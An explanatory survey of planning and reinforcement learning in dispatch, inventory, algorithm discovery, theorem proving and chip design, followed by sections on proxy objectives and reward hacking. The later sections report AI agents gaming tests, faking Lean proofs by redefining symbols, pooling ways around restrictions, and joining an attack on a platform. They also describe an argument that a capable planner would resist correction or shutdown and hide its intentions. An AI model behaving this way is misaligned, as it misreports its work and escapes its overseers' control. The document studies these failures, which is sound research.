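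The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solved this task in under 1.5 million training steps, whereas the worst-case theoretical bound was about 10²⁵. Across the environments that the algorithms solved, the rank correlation between predictions based on the effective horizon and the actual number of training steps needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. The best earlier measure had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58.

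A planner can assume that later decisions follow an existing rule instead of being random. If the bus manager assumes never replacing an engine after this decision, keeping the worn engine is worth 2 and replacing it is worth about 2.6, so one step of lookahead gives the right answer. Even a poor rule can be a better starting point than random decisions. Similarly, Laidlaw and colleagues found that their measure predicted how much a pre-trained starting policy would help PPO.

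Nobody can calculate the effective horizon of a real depot or warehouse, because that requires a complete table of states. The original analysis also excluded random outcomes and continuous actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) later extended it to problems with randomness, as in the engine example. In practice, the idea is most useful as a reason to test in a simulator whether a good first decision still helps when later decisions are mediocre.

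### Matching drivers to passengers

Ride-hailing dispatch combines a one-off optimisation with a sequential problem. At any moment, the company has to pair waiting passengers with free drivers, which a matching algorithm does well. But each trip also moves the driver, which affects who they can pick up next.

Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, described how DiDi handled the two parts separately. Every two seconds, the system scores each possible pairing, and an ordinary matching solver picks the best combination. Leaving out some weights and scaling, the score is

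chance that the trip goes ahead × (fare + value of destination − value of current location − penalties)

where the penalties cover things like a long drive to the pickup. The value of a location is an estimate of what a driver there will go on to earn. Suppose a driver can take a fare of 10 to a suburb worth 4, or a fare of 8 to the centre, worth 9. Looking only at fares favours the suburb, but counting later earnings favours the centre by 17 to 14.

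The system learns these values from the stream of trips and updates them every ten seconds. It plans only in use, when it looks one trip ahead and relies on the learned values for everything after that. Because the values start at zero, the team let their influence grow over the day. In one city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to almost zero at the end.

DiDi tested the system for two weeks in five cities, alternating every three hours with its usual short-sighted algorithm. Driver income rose by 1.3% overall, weighted by the number of requests. The two busiest cities, which supplied most of the data, gained 2.0% and 1.3%, and a third gained 0.3%. Of the two smallest, one gained 0.1% and the other lost 0.7%, and the share of trips completed fell in both. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggested that where drivers and passengers are sparse, there is little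 to gain from looking beyond the current match. This is plausible, but with so few cities it is only a guess.

The test is also harder to interpret when each decision affects the next. Each algorithm inherited the driver positions that the other had left behind, and this problem calls for special experiment designs. DiDi made the system its main dispatch method in one large city in December 2021. A later comparison with places that hadn't adopted it showed a 5.3% improvement in one major measure, although such comparisons are weaker evidence than controlled trials.

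### Ordering stock

Inventory is a sequential problem because unsold stock carries over to the next day and an order placed today may not arrive for a week. A shop that starts the day with 20 units, sells 15 and receives 10 overnight opens the next day with 15. It would have had more if it had ordered more the week before.

However, an order usually does not affect how many people want the product. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) separates demand, prices and delivery times, which past decisions do not affect, from stock, open orders and deliveries, which they do. A company can therefore replay last year's demand and calculate what would have happened under any ordering policy. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues proved in *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) that this reduces a class of these problems to supervised learning, which is ordinary machine learning from examples.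 The program does not need to experiment on real customers, which removes one of the main difficulties of reinforcement learning.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning beats a well-tuned rule. The classic rule, *base stock*, is to choose a target level and order enough to reach it. If the target is 100, and the warehouse holds 30 units with 25 more on the way, the order is 45. This rule is optimal in some simplified settings, but generally not when customers go elsewhere if an item is out of stock. Madeka and colleagues cite survey estimates that only 15% to 23% of customers are willing to wait.

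Gijsbrechts and colleagues (2022), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?*, tested a model-free algorithm on three hard textbook problems: lost sales, ordering from two suppliers, and supplying a network with several levels. The algorithm was competitive with the best existing rules. They concluded that the method was most promising where no good rule existed, and that specialised policies were still desirable. A company that already has a good rule has reason to keep it if the algorithm performs no better, since the rule is easier to run and explain.

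Madeka and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, studied a messier problem, with unpredictable delivery times, correlated demand and prices that followed competitors'. Because stock levels follow known arithmetic, their method can calculate how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would alter total profit over a replayed history, and it adjusts them accordingly. It uses a simulator in training but doesn't search through possible futures, either in training or in use. They reported that it outperformed both model-free reinforcement learning and standard inventory formulas, in simulations and in real deployments.

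Alibaba came to a different conclusion about algorithms. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds the base-stock rule into the policy. A neural network sets the target by weighting recent and forecast demand, so that products selling 10 or 10,000 units a week can share one policy. Subtraction then gives the order. The team trained the policy on replayed demand for 50,000 products over 90 days, using DDPG, a model-free algorithm that does not plan in training or in use.

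The added structure greatly improved DDPG's results. On later data, the share of days out of stock was 10 percentage points higher with plain DDPG than with the structured version, and plain DDPG held each unit about six days longer. Amazon's type of method did much better than plain DDPG, but worse than the structured version when the two measures were weighted as Alibaba weights them. Xie and colleagues gave each version only ten rounds of tuning, because one DDPG round took about 24 hours. More tuning might have narrowed the gap between plain and structured DDPG.

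In a July 2024 pilot on a tenth of Alibaba's imported products, the time stock spent in the warehouse fell by 9.5 days relative to the other products, and shortages fell slightly too. But Alibaba had picked products with serious inventory problems, and some of those would probably have improved anyway. The wider rollout in April 2025 gives a better estimate of the new policy's effect. Compared with a simulation of the old system under the same conditions, the policy cut the time in the warehouse by one day for imported products and two for domestic ones, with no clear change in shortages. Alibaba estimated that this reduced its inventory by 350 million yuan, or 7%, and saved about 13 million yuan a year in financing costs.

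The old system was partly an earlier form of reinforcement learning and partly a forecast followed by an optimiser. The optimiser used a thorough search on imported products and a quicker, cruder one on domestic products, which were far more numerous. Xie and colleagues attribute the new policy's larger gain on domestic products partly to the old system's weaker search there. By October 2025 the new policy was ordering stock for every product that Alibaba manages on its Tmall shopping site, across more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

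## Outcomes that can be checked exactly

An outcome is *exactly checkable* if a quick procedure can determine whether a proposed answer is correct, or how good it is, however it was found. For example, a short program can check whether a bus depot's driver roster gives every bus a driver and keeps everyone within the legal hours. The check is as reliable for a randomly generated roster as for one from an experienced planner.

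A precise score is not enough. The depot's maintenance budget is exact to the penny, but it still leaves out stranded passengers.

A massive search space, one of Hassabis's criteria, can be an advantage because outcomes can be checked exactly. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. A program that makes five million attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and the failures use only computing time.

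The check has to be almost perfect. If only one answer in a hundred million is correct, and the checker accepts one in every ten million wrong answers, it will accept about ten wrong answers for every correct one. Searching for longer won't improve that ratio.

### Multiplying matrices

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices (grids of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works on larger matrices if you split them into blocks and apply it at each level, so multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

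*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. The position is a three-dimensional table showing which products of matrix entries contribute to each entry of the answer. Each move specifies one multiplication and where its result goes, and the game subtracts that contribution from the table. If the table contains only zeros after 47 moves, those moves form a correct algorithm with 47 multiplications. The player loses one point per move, plus a further penalty based on how much of the table remains if the moves run out.

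The agent, AlphaTensor, chose its moves with an AlphaZero-style tree search. It used the search both in training and to find the algorithms, but running a finished algorithm requires no planning because it is a fixed list of arithmetic steps. Most positions had more than 10¹² possible moves, so the search considered only a sample suggested by the neural network. AlphaTensor also evaluated positions using an optimistic estimate of the final score, whereas AlphaZero uses the average. This optimism makes sense when only the best game counts, but it would be reckless in a controller whose average and worst results matter.

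AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. This was the first improvement in that setting on Strassen's method, which uses 49. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

Simpler searches have since beaten several of its records. One family of methods starts with a correct algorithm and makes small changes, called flips, that keep it correct. For example, suppose an algorithm adds x·y to one entry of the answer and x·z to another. It could instead add x·y to both entries and x·(z − y) to the second. The answer is the same, and if y and z are equal, the second product is zero and the algorithm needs one fewer multiplication.

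Medley, Gokul and colleagues credit this approach with the modulo-2 records for 5 × 5, 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 matrices (*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*, 2026). Their own program, which takes more than a billion random steps per second on one graphics processor, cut the 7 × 7 record from 248 to 245 multiplications. Perminov combined flips with a method for building large algorithms from small ones, and improved the results for 207 of 680 matrix formats (*Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, 2026). Neither method uses a learned policy or plans ahead.

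AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, took a different approach to finding faster matrix multiplication methods. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. It also found a 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, for which AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method does not work. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* reported a better bound on how fast the work grows for very large matrices, an improvement comparable in size to most from the past 40 years.

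Matrix multiplication suits automated search very well, but it doesn't necessarily need reinforcement learning. Since anyone can check an answer, researchers can switch to a method that needs less computation as soon as they find one.

### Sorting numbers

AlphaDev, also from DeepMind, applied the same approach to short sorting programs, which larger sorting routines call repeatedly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each move adds one processor instruction to a program. The reward depends on whether the program gives correct output on test inputs, and on either how short or how fast it is. AlphaDev used tree search to choose the instructions, but the finished programs run without any search.

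AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human program. Its program for four numbers tied the human one at 28, and its program for five used 42 instead of 46. Engineers translated AlphaDev's discoveries into C++, and the code was added to a widely used standard library after a review. Sorting five numbers became up to 70% faster, but sorting more than 250,000 became only about 1.7% faster, because short sorts are a small part of sorting a long list.

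*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) explains why testing can prove that these sorting programs are correct. The programs only compare their inputs with one another, so they treat 1, 2, 3 the same way as 10, 20, 30. A program that sorts all six orderings of three different numbers will therefore sort any three numbers, and for five numbers there are 120 orderings to test. AlphaDev's other main result, a routine for decoding compactly stored integers, ran about three times as fast as the human version, but the evidence that it was correct was weaker because the game checked it on just 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses.

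Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a search that made random edits to programs. When it started from scratch, it failed to find the best programs even after trying vastly more candidates than AlphaDev. It matched AlphaDev on all three fixed-length sorts, with less computation, when it started from a good human program. AlphaDev still did better on programs that handle inputs of varying length, where the number of instructions doesn't predict speed well.

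Ullrich and Hack then wrote a conventional search that ran on a notebook computer and was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev. For instance, it discards any partial program that has overwritten one of the numbers, since no later instruction can recover that number. They also proved that sorting four numbers takes at least 20 instructions, not counting those that load and store the numbers. AlphaDev's program has 28 instructions, eight of which load and store the numbers, so it was already as short as possible.

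Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that a brute-force search had ruled out any program shorter than 17 instructions for sorting three numbers. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, produced one with 14 by using a loop, and suggested that Mankowitz and colleagues had probably meant only programs without branches.

### Proving theorems

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, another DeepMind agent descended from AlphaZero, which uses Lean as its environment.

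The state is what remains to be proved, and a move is a *tactic*, a command that transforms the goal or splits it into parts. Each tactic lowers the score by one point. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts, so two branches of five steps score better than one of three and one of seven. This encourages the agent to divide problems evenly. The search has to prove every part, and it gives priority to the part that looks hardest.

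A theorem prover needs many different problems to train on, whereas every game of Go begins from the same position. To supply them for AlphaProof, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but they were still useful for training because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove a statement even if it didn't match the original problem.

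AlphaProof plans both during training and when solving new problems. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one of Google's AI chips and 43.7% with 12 hours. For harder problems, it generates hundreds of thousands of variants of each one and trains on them. With a large computing budget, this raised the score to 58.3%.

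In the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Human experts first translated the problems into Lean, and each solution took two to three days. With a separate geometry program, the combined system scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model proposed 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof disproved about 99% of the wrong ones for two problems, but only 7% for the third.

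Not all provers use tree search. Hubert and colleagues list HyperTree Proof Search and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 among earlier systems that did. Baldur instead writes a whole proof at once, while Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 use language models that mix explanations with formal proof. Provers developed after AlphaProof also differ in method. Harmonic's Aristotle, which reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems, uses a form of Monte Carlo search. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which proved five of the six problems, uses a language model that writes and revises whole proofs.

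By late 2026, AI systems had gone beyond competition problems and produced Lean-checked proofs of famous open problems. These results are evidence for tree search only where the developers have documented its use, because a finished proof doesn't show how the system found it.

### Routes that may fail in the flask

Chemists often plan a synthesis backwards. They start from the molecule they want, work out which simpler molecules could react to form it, and repeat until they reach ingredients they can buy. In *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI*, Segler, Preuss and Waller (2018) used Monte Carlo tree search for this. One neural network suggested reactions, and another filtered out those unlikely to work. The networks learned from millions of published reactions instead of by trial and error, so the system used planning but not reinforcement learning.

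It found routes for almost twice as many molecules as an older computer method and ran about thirty times faster. In a blind comparison, 45 chemists showed no overall preference between its routes and published ones.

A computer can check exactly whether a synthesis route ends in purchasable ingredients, but not whether the reactions will work. A reaction may produce the wrong compound or too little of the right one. The chemists in the comparison judged the routes on paper. Published records contain far more successes than failures, which makes it harder to learn which reactions fail.

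*A robotic platform for flow synthesis of organic compounds informed by AI planning* (Coley et al., 2019) describes a robotic system that made 15 drug-like molecules from computer-proposed routes, although expert chemists had to supply details of the procedures. AstraZeneca has used AiZynthFinder, an open-source planner built around tree search, for several years. These tools are useful because a chemist reviews each route and a failed reaction normally wastes only time and materials. But each laboratory test is slow, so a planner can't make millions of real attempts as AlphaTensor could.

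### The dispute over AlphaChip

Chip layout has a slow final check too. Engineers must place large components, mostly blocks of memory, and a great many small cells. They can then use design software to route the wires and measure speed, power and area, but this takes too long to do for every layout a learning agent tries.

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained their agent on a quick estimate of layout quality that combined wire length, wire crowding and component density. The agent, which Google later named AlphaChip, places the large components one at a time without planning, and a conventional program places the small cells. The team reported that in under six hours the method produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all the main measures. Google used it in designing its AI chips.

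Critics doubted that the agent beat existing software. In a 2022 manuscript, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, another group at Google argued that simulated annealing did at least as well. This decades-old method makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes less likely to accept changes that make it worse.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) then published an independent test, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released and compared it with annealing, commercial software and human designers. Annealing and the commercial tool generally did better than the agent. The quick estimate of a layout's quality was a poor guide to the final measurements, so a layout could score better on the estimate without becoming a better chip. The agent's results also got worse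 without the initial layout that Google's code took from commercial software.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the comparisons in the 2021 paper were too weak and left out information needed to reproduce them. *Nature* added a warning to the paper while it investigated, and later removed the warning. In September 2024, *Nature* published an addendum, and Google made a pre-trained version of the agent available.

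Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objecting mainly that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the agent on other chips, although learning from earlier designs was central to the method. They added that the test used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and relied on older types of chip. They said the initial layout served only to group the small cells, and the method worked without it. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

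The objection about pre-training is serious, but outsiders could not easily have addressed it in 2023, when Google had not released a pre-trained agent. Google's strongest evidence is that it reported using AlphaChip in three further generations of its AI chips. For 25 blocks of the Trillium chip, it reported wires 6.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. This shows that the tool is useful to Google, but not whether annealing or commercial software would have done better on the same blocks, which was the critics' question. Outsiders can't test that because the designs are confidential.

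Goldie and Mirhoseini launched a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence, in December 2025, and it raised $300 million the following month. The funding doesn't settle the technical dispute over AlphaChip. There is good evidence that AlphaChip works as a tool, but the claim that it beats the best conventional methods has not been publicly proven. The dispute has little bearing on whether the chips are safe, because they go through the usual engineering checks either way.

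### What a check can miss

When an agent is used at design time, its failed attempts are harmless, and nobody has to trust it or understand its neural network, because its output can be checked. A correct sorting program stays correct even if the agent that found it would fail on the next problem. But the check covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down.

Ullrich and Hack's definition of sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain the same numbers as the input. Without the second requirement, a program could pass by copying the smallest number into every position. Other omissions are harder to spot. AlphaTensor's main score counted multiplications but not the additions and memory transfers that also take time. Perminov notes that AI-discovered algorithms often use fractions, large integers or complex numbers, which make them slower on real hardware. When Fawzi and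 colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed instead, the algorithms tuned for one type of chip did less well on another.

Even a formal proof is useful only if its statement matches the intended problem. Hubert and colleagues found that some problems in a standard benchmark had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that doesn't solve the intended problem. Their best system for translating problems into Lean got only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems right on its first attempt. People therefore still need to check a theorem's statement, even if they never read its proof.

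The checking software also needs safeguards. AlphaProof's environment temporarily marks unfinished parts of a proof as complete so that the search can work on one part at a time. A proof that still contained one of these placeholders would be invalid, so a separate final check confirms that the finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

An answer can meet every technical requirement and still be dangerous to use. A synthesis planner that checks only whether a route is feasible will plan routes to poisons as well as medicines, so someone has to control which molecules people may request.

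## Objectives that stand in for what is wanted

Few practical problems have an outcome that anyone can check exactly. A bus depot's purpose is to get people to their destinations on time, but its managers may find it easier to count late trips or add up repair bills. A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity used in place of what people want, like the quick estimate of layout quality that AlphaChip trained on. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

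Rawat observes that engineers typically take the objective as given and concentrate on computing a good policy, whereas economists put much of their effort into working out what the objective is. Taking the objective as given does no harm in chess, where the rules define winning, but in a bus depot the chosen objective may be wrong, and a better algorithm would then pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

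A proxy can be faulty in several ways:

- **It leaves out a term.** A repair budget omits stranded passengers, much as YouTube's watch-time objective omitted whether people were satisfied with what they watched.
- **It gives goals the wrong weights.** The depot's objective might include both fuel and delays, but make delays so cheap that the policy has every bus crawl along to save diesel.
- **It relies on a measurement that the agent can influence.** If the agent also writes the timetable, it can add twenty minutes to every journey, and hardly any bus will be late.

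Engineers can add a term to the reward formula or change a weight, but that may not help when the agent can influence the measurement, because a correct formula can still receive a false number. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but positioned itself between the object and the camera in a way that fooled the network judging its performance.

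### A good measure until something optimises it

Suppose the depot schedules 100 trips a day with 30 passengers each, and longer overnight inspections prevent breakdowns. The proxy is the number of late trips, and the goal is to get as many passengers as possible to their destinations on time.

| Action | Late trips | Passengers on time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect for one hour | 20 | 2,400 |
| Inspect for two hours | 12 | 2,640 |
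| Inspect for three hours | 8 | 2,760 |
| Cancel every trip | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimises late trips will cancel the whole service, even though this proxy ranks the three inspection lengths correctly. A manager with years of inspection records would reasonably conclude that late trips were an excellent measure. The records won't show the failure if no manager has ever cancelled the service. Planning can make such a failure more likely, because a planner searches for the highest-scoring future, however unfamiliar it is.

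### Which proxies can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe no matter how an agent improves its score. Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

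Switching from π′ to π would then improve the proxy while making the real outcome worse.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, switching from one set of rooms to another can never raise the proxy while lowering the true total. If it counts only the attic, the two rewards are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone, worth 1 to the owner, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

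Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The first policy gets the higher proxy score (0.5 versus 0.4) but has the lower true value (0.5 versus 1.4).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the set of policies includes all those that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. The same holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that always take the same action in the same state, provided the numbers of states and actions are finite.

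The theorem shows that a misleading pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the harm will be large. The definition also counts harmless cases. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. A dishwashing reward would rank that policy too low, but nobody expects the robot to find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and noted in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. Still, the theorem means that a designer can't show a proxy is safe merely by arguing that it includes most of what matters.

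### More capable agents with worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty proxies more. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. The agents were model-free and did not plan during training or use.

The study varied capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting, and tested whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

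| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
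| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Shooting penalised | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The clearest failure involved self-driving cars joining a motorway. The goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Cars controlled by smaller neural networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Cars controlled by larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped cars never reached their destinations. This behaviour appeared suddenly beyond a certain network size, so extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

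Increasing other kinds of capability had similar effects. Finer control of acceleration left the traffic proxy about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection had the same effect in the pandemic task, though only a slight one. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

The pandemic and glucose results are more debatable. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because restrictions without visible signs of infection could be politically damaging, but some governments might welcome the policy. In the glucose simulator, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency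 visit, the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues assumed a patient whose true objective is to minimize cost, but many patients and doctors would put health first.

Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and the true reward were usually positively correlated even where hacking occurred. The exception was the motorway case with average speed as the proxy. Automatic detectors, which compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, were unreliable. Each scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

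### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A correlation depends on whose behaviour produced the data. In ordinary human driving, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this dependence.

One definition of reward hacking starts from a *base policy*, an existing way of acting such as ordinary driving. A proxy is any quantity that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues', and often closer to what an operator needs to know, because the base policy can be the one already in use.

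Their remedy is to maximise

proxy return − λ · √χ², where λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that if a policy's proxy return exceeds the base policy's by more than the penalty, its true reward is also higher.

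At the depot, suppose managers use each inspection length on 33 days in every 100 and cancel the service on the remaining day. The correlation between fewer late trips and more passengers on time is then only 0.26, but fewer late trips still counts as a proxy. Measured in standard deviations, carrying on as before scores zero. Always cancelling improves the proxy by 2.6 and incurs a penalty of 9.6, for a total of −7.0, so the penalty rules out this harmful policy. But the full penalty also rules out the best policy, always inspecting for three hours, which improves the proxy by 1.0 and incurs a penalty of 1.4, for a total of −0.4.

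Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on agents that did not plan, using three of Pan and colleagues' settings. In their glucose experiment, health was the true objective and the proxy favoured cheaper treatment, the reverse of the earlier arrangement. Without a penalty, the traffic agent's true score was about 25 times worse than the base policy's. The best version of the penalty closed the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward by 84% in traffic and 86% in glucose control, but only 21% in the pandemic. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by measuring the true reward. Designers of a real system often can't do that, so their gains are likely to be smaller.

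Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares only the actions chosen in each situation, so it can miss small changes that add up. If an agent gives slightly less insulin every time, each action looks normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In the glucose and pandemic experiments, penalties on actions alone did not meaningfully improve on the base policy.

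### Language-model agents that game their tests

Language models that write code often train on a proxy too, earning a reward when their code passes a set of tests. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports that when experimental models learned to exploit such rewards in training, other bad behaviour increased at the same time, including deceptive answers. Two released models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed none of this behaviour on the same evaluations.

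One remedy was to add a line to the training prompt saying the hack was acceptable. The researchers hypothesized that models had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other misconduct, and that the extra line broke this association. A commentary, *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), objects that relying on prompt wording does not fix the problem. The line also addresses the wider misconduct without removing the flaw in the reward.

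Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 33% broke it in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

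Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports further results from the study, which consisted of 17 experiments on six models. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. When a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, 59 of 172 agents still cheated. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. In most of the experiments, the researchers planted the first violation, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins.

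An informal test had a different result. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the hack. Mawer concluded that the rules for accepting work are a greater danger than the code agents see, which fits Vaid's finding about the acceptance sentence.

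Even a formal proof checker can accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematics problems in Lean. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true while leaving its text unchanged. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

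Agents have also shared shortcuts outside planned experiments. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were supposed only to read the internet, but they found a way to write to an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and ways around their restrictions. The evaluator METR (2026) investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents came across an unsanctioned message board and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. It is therefore unclear how much the board changed their behaviour.

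All these cases are better evidence about objectives than about planning. Language models can reason in text before they act, but that reasoning need not use a model to compare possible futures.

### The dispute over open-ended tasks

A depot's managers can list most of what they want. It is much harder to write a reward for an assistant whose user asks it to "improve my fitness" over several years. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that future agents should handle such tasks by learning mostly from their own experience and planning with a learned model of the world.

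*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that rewards should come from measured consequences, such as heart rate or exam results. An expert who judges advice before anyone has tried it may reject a good but unfamiliar strategy, which limits what the agent can learn. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that agents learning from experience could become extremely capable, but argues that measured consequences are still proxies for what people want. For example, a powerful agent that maximised fitness readings might force its user to exercise endlessly.

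Silver and Sutton recognise that a single measurement is too crude, so they propose a neural network that combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If the goal is fitness, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes objects that choosing among many combinations doesn't help if a powerful agent would behave dangerously under all of them.

They also propose using feedback from users to adjust the network. The agent would optimise the measurements, while a second process would try to increase user satisfaction by changing how the network combines them. People could then correct a bad reward gradually. In their example, signs of human concern would change the reward of an agent making paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

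Byrnes replies that correction works only while the agent can't prevent it. Engineers today notice bad behaviour, edit the reward and train again. A sufficiently capable planner with different goals would treat editing or shutdown as an obstacle to plan around, and might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. User satisfaction is also a measurement the agent can influence, for instance by flattering the user.

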